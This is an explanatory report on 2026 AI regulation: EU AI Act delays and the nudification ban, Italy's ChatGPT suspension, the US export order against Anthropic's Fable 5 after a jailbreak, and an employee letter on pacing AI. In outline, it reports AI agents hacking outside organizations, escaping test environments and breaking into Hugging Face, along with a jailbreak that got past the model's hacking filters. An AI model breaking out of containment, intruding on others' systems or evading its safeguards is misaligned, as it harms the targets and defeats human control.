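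In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, has said the office's questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

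The investigation may fail because the agents escaped during testing, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. Lawyers told reporters that the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. If they are right, the Commission could recall a model that behaves badly after its release but could not stop a lab from testing the next one carelessly. California's attorney general is trying to address testing before release with his public nuisance suit.

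### How the high-risk duties slipped

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French lab Mistral, publicly asked the Commission for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. On November 19 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

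The official reason for postponing the duties was that the technical standards companies were supposed to rely on were late. These standards turn a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" into something an engineer can test, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. A company could still have tried to comply without them, but it would have had to guess what was enough. The European Union's text also says that countries were slow to set up their authorities and that starting on time risked a significant increase in costs.

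This was a real problem, but it also suited companies that wanted a delay for other reasons. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the changes as part of an effort to "boost Europe's competitiveness". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who steered the bill through the European Parliament with Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

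The United States had also been pressing. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, he said, discriminated against American companies. The threat's effect is hard to judge. The amending law does not mention it, and the Commission had reason enough to act without it, since Europe's own manufacturers were asking for the same thing.

More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions objected in November 2025, calling the wider package of digital changes the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Parliament nevertheless adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament's main change to the delay was to set fixed dates, whereas the Commission had wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, with a final deadline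 in case they never were.

Talks with the national governments broke down in late April and succeeded on May 7, after nine hours. The compromise moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the EU's machinery law, following lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The European Parliament approved the result in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. Support had fallen from 89% of those voting to 65%. Almost all the lost votes became abstentions, which suggests that many members disliked the compromise but did not want to be responsible for defeating it. If the bill had failed, the original duties would have started within weeks, without the standards.

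The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, six days before the deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now have until December 2, 2027, sixteen months more than before. AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028, a year more.

The delay will be permanent for some systems. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly, and companies can keep selling new units of an exempt model. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet the conditions if it makes no such change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies an incentive to launch products before the duties begin, and the postponement gives them sixteen more months to do so.

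The National Law Review warned companies not to read the Omnibus as a broad pause, despite Kokalari's description of it. The rules for general-purpose models still started on August 2. New duties to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot started the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### From the Grok scandal to a ban

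A scandal prompted the ban on nudification, which was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. In late December, Musk's lab xAI gave its chatbot Grok a new image-editing feature on the social network X. Within days people were using it to make realistic sexual pictures of real women and girls. Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* cites an estimate of at least 6,700 such images from January 5 and 6. A Commission spokesman called them "appalling" and "clearly illegal".

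Governments in Asia acted first. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within the week. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act. The Commission opened one on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris, and Ireland's data protection authority began its own inquiry.

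xAI changed the product while most of these cases were still starting. On January 9 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which British ministers called insulting to victims. Five days later it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis, for paying users either, and that it would block such requests in places where the images were illegal. The Asian governments lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after xAI had promised safeguards. The fix was incomplete, since Reuters reporters could still get sexualized pictures of real people out of Grok in early February.

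The AI Act played no part in this because it did not then ban systems for making such images. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), two policy staff at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that it should. The Digital Services Act mainly deals with how images spread on platforms, whereas a ban under the AI Act would apply to the tool that makes them. Lawmakers added a ban to the Omnibus "following global outrage" over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

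The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system in either of two situations:

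- The system is meant to produce such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put in reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A dedicated undressing app that ignores consent is therefore illegal, while a general image generator like Grok may stay on sale if its safeguards are good enough. For the big companies, the "ban" is a condition on release. Euronews (2026) described the May deal as making developers of large models "directly responsible" if people use their systems for such images. The final text is milder. A company whose safeguards match the state of the art does not break the law merely because somebody gets around them. The text also does not restrict what a company may develop before it sells anything.

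A day or two after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the law, but small sites will remain hard to police. xAI has offices, customers and revenue in Europe that a regulator can reach, whereas a small website can hide its owner, move to another host and run on an open-weight image model that no one can recall. The Commission seems to be targeting the services these sites depend on. On the day the ban started, it demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep nudification apps from spreading on their platforms, Benton reported in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026).

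### Why lawmakers banned one use and spared the others

A lack of standards cannot explain why lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties but brought in the ban. They said they delayed the duties because companies had no standards to tell them what counted as enough. But the ban requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which is at least as vague, and no standard defined that either. Companies got about four months to comply. Lawmakers who cared enough about a harm were willing to let companies work out a vague duty for themselves.

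Money is a larger part of the explanation for why lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties but agreed on the ban. The duties would have fallen on thousands of employers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers, many of them European, and each had a trade association and a national government to speak for it. Germany's chancellor intervened for machine builders, but undressing apps were not going to get that kind of support. The company at the center of the scandal was American, and by the time lawmakers agreed on the ban, it had already promised most of what the ban would require, so it had little left to lose.

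The harm was also easy to see. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online knows what happened and roughly which tool made it, whereas someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program will probably never find out, and so won't complain to a newspaper or a member of Parliament.

Combining the two measures also helped both pass. Because the Omnibus had a hard deadline, a ban attached to it could become law within months instead of waiting years for a bill of its own. The ban gave members who disliked the delay something in the bill to defend. McNamara said he was "proud that this Parliament fought for the ban". No one can tell how many members would have voted against the bill without the ban, but with 174 abstentions it probably mattered to some.

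The ban took effect eleven months after the scandal, which was quick for the EU. But the regulators using older laws, and the three governments that blocked the service, had got xAI to change Grok long before then.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy had shown in 2023 how quickly a regulator could act under an older law. On March 20, a bug in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

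The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which had applied since 2018. Article 58 lets a national authority temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for using so much of it to train its models, gave false information about people, and did not check whether users were old enough. The law was not written for chatbots, but a chatbot cannot run without processing what its users type. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy and refunded its subscribers there.

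Like California's suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis, the order took effect before the company could argue its case, so OpenAI had every reason to settle quickly. In April the Garante published its conditions. OpenAI had to:

- explain on its website how it used personal data, including for training;
- stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
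- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and ask for false statements to be corrected or erased;
- ask users' age at once, and plan a proper age check for later;
- advertise in the Italian media to tell people about all this.

OpenAI met enough of these for the Garante to let ChatGPT return on April 28, four weeks after it went offline. The restraint ended because the safeguards were in place, which is true of few attempts to stop an AI system. But the safeguards were modest. OpenAI did not have to retrain a model or remove anyone's data from GPT-4, and it kept improving its products for the rest of the world throughout.

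OpenAI also lost little from the suspension. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million for the same violations. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly twenty times what it had earned in Italy over the period in question, which puts those earnings below €1 million. The bigger risk for OpenAI was that other countries would copy Italy, and Europe's privacy regulators had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT within two weeks of the order.

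A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so OpenAI paid nothing. But OpenAI had made the changes the Garante wanted almost three years earlier, and the fine alone would not have secured them.

One national regulator could move this fast partly because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time. Under the privacy law, a company with a main office in the EU answers chiefly to the regulator in that country, which for OpenAI has been Ireland since February 2024. Regulators in other countries can still act alone in an emergency, but only for up to three months. Companies without a main office in the EU can still face action from individual national regulators. The Garante used the same power in January 2025 against the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. That October it used it against Clothoff, a nudification app run from the British Virgin Islands, fourteen months before the EU's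 own ban began.

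## The US order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Italy's regulator had used a privacy law to take ChatGPT offline. In June 2026 the US government used an export law to do the same to two much stronger models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched both on Tuesday, June 9. On Friday evening the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both off for everybody. Fable 5 stayed off for nearly 19 days. This was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

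Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a program in which organizations look for flaws in their own software and fix them before hackers find them. Fable 5 is the public version, with filters that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without such safeguards, so a flaw in the filters was bound to cause alarm.

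### Three days on sale

The events that led to the order began at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which has put at least $13 billion into the company. In the week of June 11, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models, but the government issued an order only to Anthropic.

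Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports differing accounts of Friday. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, use either model. Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

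Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American. People sign up for AI services with an email address and do not state their nationality, and they can disguise their location with cheap software, as the R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out. Even perfect location data would not have been enough, because the order also covered a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

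Anthropic itself decided to shut out everyone, though the order left it little choice that evening. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. An approved list is practical for a product with about a hundred institutional customers, but it would not have worked for Fable 5. That model stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored access the next day.

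### Whether using a model counts as an export

Unlike Cruise's driverless cars, frontier models need no permit in the United States, so the Commerce Department created a license requirement overnight, for one company. It used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau tell a company privately, without first consulting the public, that a particular item now needs a license. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

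The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to the foreigner's home country. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The framework fits a model's weights best, since the weights are the technology itself, but they never leave Anthropic's servers.

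The order's power over ordinary customers therefore depends on whether letting people use a model "releases" the technology in it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does. Commerce has classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can recover the source code from it with much effort.

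The government could respond that using a model gives away more than it seems to, because a rival lab can ask it an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs do this, which is called distillation. But distillation takes great effort, as does reverse-engineering object code, and the rules do not treat the possibility of reverse-engineering object code as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which would have been pointless if the law already covered them.

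Commerce weakened its position by its choice of rule. It cited a regulation on military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to citizens of every country, including allies. In its letter, Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, when the case was still at an early stage.

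The order's validity was doubtful, but it still stopped the model. Like Cruise, Anthropic had to obey first and argue afterwards, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the negotiations did. Export restrictions also have an obvious gap, since they have so far not covered open-weight models, as Reddie noted.

### What the government disclosed

The letter gave little detail about what Anthropic had done wrong. Anthropic says officials described the jailbreak verbally but showed it no written evidence. The public saw the letter four days later, when Bloomberg published a copy.

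In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The departments of State, Defense and Energy help review applications for export licenses, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter that makes a license necessary. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

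Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the center's researchers tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of the researchers' opinion, published while the company was repairing relations with the government. If this account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because its own testers did not think Fable 5 was poorly protected when it went on sale.

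Legislators of both parties objected more to how the decision was made than to its aim. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and why Commerce had not followed the public process the law sets out for controlling a new technology. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that political appointees were making decisions that experts should make, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. The committee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, thought the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a national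 security issue but worried about cutting off American companies and allies.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Congress would have to provide that protection by law, and several bills now propose it.

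### How serious the flaw was

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had done little more than ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix any problems. The model found a few minor flaws and showed how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later repeated the exercise with weaker models, both its own and other companies', including one from China. Many of them found the same flaws, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

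The government gave a much more serious account. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" work and that Amodei had refused to fix it, so the administration had reluctantly imposed the controls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". The official also claimed that Anthropic had said Amodei could not be reached because he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said that there was no retreat, that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

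Security experts mostly took Anthropic's side on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and concluded that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, collected nearly 150 signatures from security leaders on a letter asking the administration to back down, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris's opinion is the most useful because she had seen the evidence, though she saw it because Anthropic asked her to assess it.

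The experts make a strong case against this particular order but a weaker general defense of Fable 5, because the next bypass might do more harm even if this one revealed nothing new. Only the filters kept the public from using the model's ability to hack better than nearly any human, so an official who had just learned of a gap in them had reason to ask what else might get through. But the government reportedly wanted filters that nobody could bypass, which no lab knows how to build. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a withdrawal, no lab could release a new model.

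Officials may also have been worried about China. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

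An export control makes more sense as a response to Chinese access than to a faulty filter. But Anthropic says the White House never mentioned China in their talks about the order, and repairing the filter would not have affected Chinese access.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Many people suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for an earlier contract dispute. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. When the two sides could not agree, the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which no American business had been labeled before. The label barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and barred contractors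 from using them in any work for the Pentagon.

In that dispute the government punished Anthropic for restricting certain uses of its models, whereas in June it acted because Anthropic would not withhold a model. The label also differed in relying on the government's power as a customer, which lets it refuse to buy a product and make its contractors do the same, but not keep the product from anyone else.

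Anthropic challenged the label in court. In June, Rozenshtein called the government's legal position dubious. Anthropic has since been preparing to sell shares to the public, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* still lists a federal court fight among the matters its prospectus must cover.

Sacks denied any link between the quarrel and the export order. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made that harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, said he was skeptical because the administration had announced its dislike of the company. But within two weeks the administration also restricted the next model from OpenAI, which was on good terms with the White House. Sam Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month. The security worry was probably genuine, and the quarrel probably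 made officials quicker to give Anthropic an order.

### What Anthropic gave up

Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interferes with more harmless programming work than the old one did. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

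Anthropic promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks;
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
- help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The restraint ended with a new safeguard in place, as Italy's did. It is doubtful that the new filter made anyone safer, since Anthropic found that weaker models already on sale could do what it prevents. The government gained more from the promises, which also apply to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

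Anthropic has not yet published audited accounts, so the amount of revenue it lost is unknown. Its annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) still grew from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion in July, according to the Weiss Ratings investors' newsletter *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. An order against a model that customers had relied on for a year would have done far more damage.

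While the order was in force, the forecasting firm FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, reasoning that the company would have to disclose to investors that the government could switch off its best product. Fortune (2026) warned that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries, but added that Europe had no real alternative to offer them. It gave no evidence that any customer had left.

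The order also disrupted Anthropic's customers. Companies whose software automatically moved to Anthropic's newest model had to redirect it, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to check even the tools their foreign employees used indirectly. Although the order was meant to protect against hacking, the defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

### A voluntary review with penalties behind it

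Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that took a milder approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

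Officials also had to design the voluntary framework for giving the government up to 30 days' early access to such models. Developers may work with the government to choose which partners get a model next, but the framework does not give officials the right to refuse a release.

The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, but another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which included Commerce's power over exports. Lutnick could therefore require Anthropic to get a license without contradicting the president, although a developer who had read the order would hardly have expected it. Fox Business' sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new policy. Anthropic's side says it warned the government of the launch date several times and heard no objection. The framework did not exist yet, so neither had an agreed procedure to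 follow.

After June, developers could no longer treat the review as entirely optional. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and a person familiar with the episode called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

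### When the government asks

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners before releasing it widely. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to limit a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

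OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, to about 20 partners, The Next Web (2026) reported. It also delayed the wide release of two cheaper versions, one of which performed about as well as a model it already sold. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making the arrangement permanent because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, but called it the quickest way to a wide release. The administration approved, and OpenAI released Sol to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the limited launch, according to Quartz (2026).

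The request hurt OpenAI less than the order hurt Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), customers did not lose anything they were already using, and the company had already planned two more weeks of safety testing by its staff and outside experts before the full launch. OpenAI also did not gain Anthropic's customers by cooperating, since Fable 5 was back on sale eight days before Sol reached the public.

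It is unclear how much the order against Anthropic influenced OpenAI's agreement. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Fable 5 went offline. But by the time Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on June 24, he had seen that Lutnick could force a company's models offline if it said no.

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic that fall to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank accounts and private messages, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found. They did not announce a pause, but in a joint statement on December 5 they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

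VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the NSA's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Cryptography research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Order, with criminal and civil penalties | Request | Reported request, which the NSA disputes |
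| Stage | On sale | Before general release | Research inside the labs |
| What the company did | Switched the model off for everyone | Served about 20 approved partners | Restricted access to the findings |
| Length | Nearly 19 days | 13 days | No pause announced |

If the NSA made the cryptography request, it was asking for work inside the labs to stop, not just for a delay in selling a product. Outsiders would struggle to verify such a pause, and export controls barely apply to work inside a lab unless a foreign employee is involved.

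## The 2026 letter by employees of AI companies

On July 28, 2026, four weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI down, though they did not want it slowed yet. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They meant deliberately slowing recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI.

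The signatories did not specify the tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some experts suggested a deal like those on nuclear weapons, in which each country limits itself and can check that the others do too. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the restrained wording was skillful. The letter separated preparing to intervene from intervening now, replaced "pause" with "pacing", and did not spell out the worst dangers. That made it easier to sign, but it is hard to tell from a signature when somebody would want to slow down, or by how much.

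### Who signed

The table shows where the first 1,134 signatories worked, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

| Employer | Signatories | Share | Senior people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, co-founders |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
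| Google | 191 | 17% | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
| Others | 18 | 2% | John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines |

The statement's website later listed 1,171 names, and by August 2 the count had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, although Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement.

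The signatories turned to the government because they thought no company could slow down alone. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down. A lab that slowed down would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and the technology would advance anyway. The government could hold every American lab to the same rules and check that they complied, though it would still need other countries to join in.

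This reasoning also made the statement easy for employers to accept, because it did not ask any of them to change what they were doing. Schulman went somewhat further in a comment beside his signature, saying he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### How the companies and the government responded

Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had already discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Anthropic had taken a similar position on June 4, saying the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Quartz (2026). At these two companies, then, employees and management broadly agreed. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los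 Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The government did less. It started its voluntary review of new models in early August, but President Trump had ordered the review eight weeks before the statement appeared. The review covers one model at a time, whereas the signatories wanted a way to control the speed of research. On September 13 a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen", and said "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

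The US government later took some steps toward what the signatories wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the White House with moving in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also says that a later White House accord on superintelligence recommended letting outside evaluators work inside labs. A hotline could help the two governments in an emergency, but neither could use it to slow research.

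### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, left the industry, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Six weeks earlier he had signed the July statement, which asked the government for help.

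Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By September 13 they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI over safety, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular rule. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors but expected it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said.

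Coxon's warning was hard to dismiss mainly because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic could have described Coxon, who had been there for four months, as a recent hire who had not worked out, but it could hardly say that about Hubinger, who still worked there and was in charge of studying the problem.

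### What changed the chief executives' minds

Four days after Coxon resigned, the heads of rival labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Amodei had asked in July for the option to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12, he said that the labs must do it. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it "the right path forward" at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

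Amodei says he changed his mind because AI progress has accelerated sharply since the summer and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He uses the July statement's phrase but does not say that the statement persuaded him. He also does not mention Coxon as a reason, but this omission proves little, because a chief executive has a motive not to admit that a resignation made him change his position.

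Altman's earlier remarks are better evidence that the incidents mattered. By the end of July, about six weeks before Coxon resigned, he had said that the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", that OpenAI had paused its own model training because of it, and that developers might have to pace AI.

The break-in probably influenced the employees too. Nolan links it to the July statement, and Coxon told Mills that the summer's incidents had made the danger evident. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as details of the break-in emerged. If the same events alarmed both staff and executives, the executives might have changed their position even if no employee had said anything. But the incidents do not explain everything, since Anthropic had asked for a way to slow down almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the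 break-in. The July statement is about automated research and does not mention hacking.

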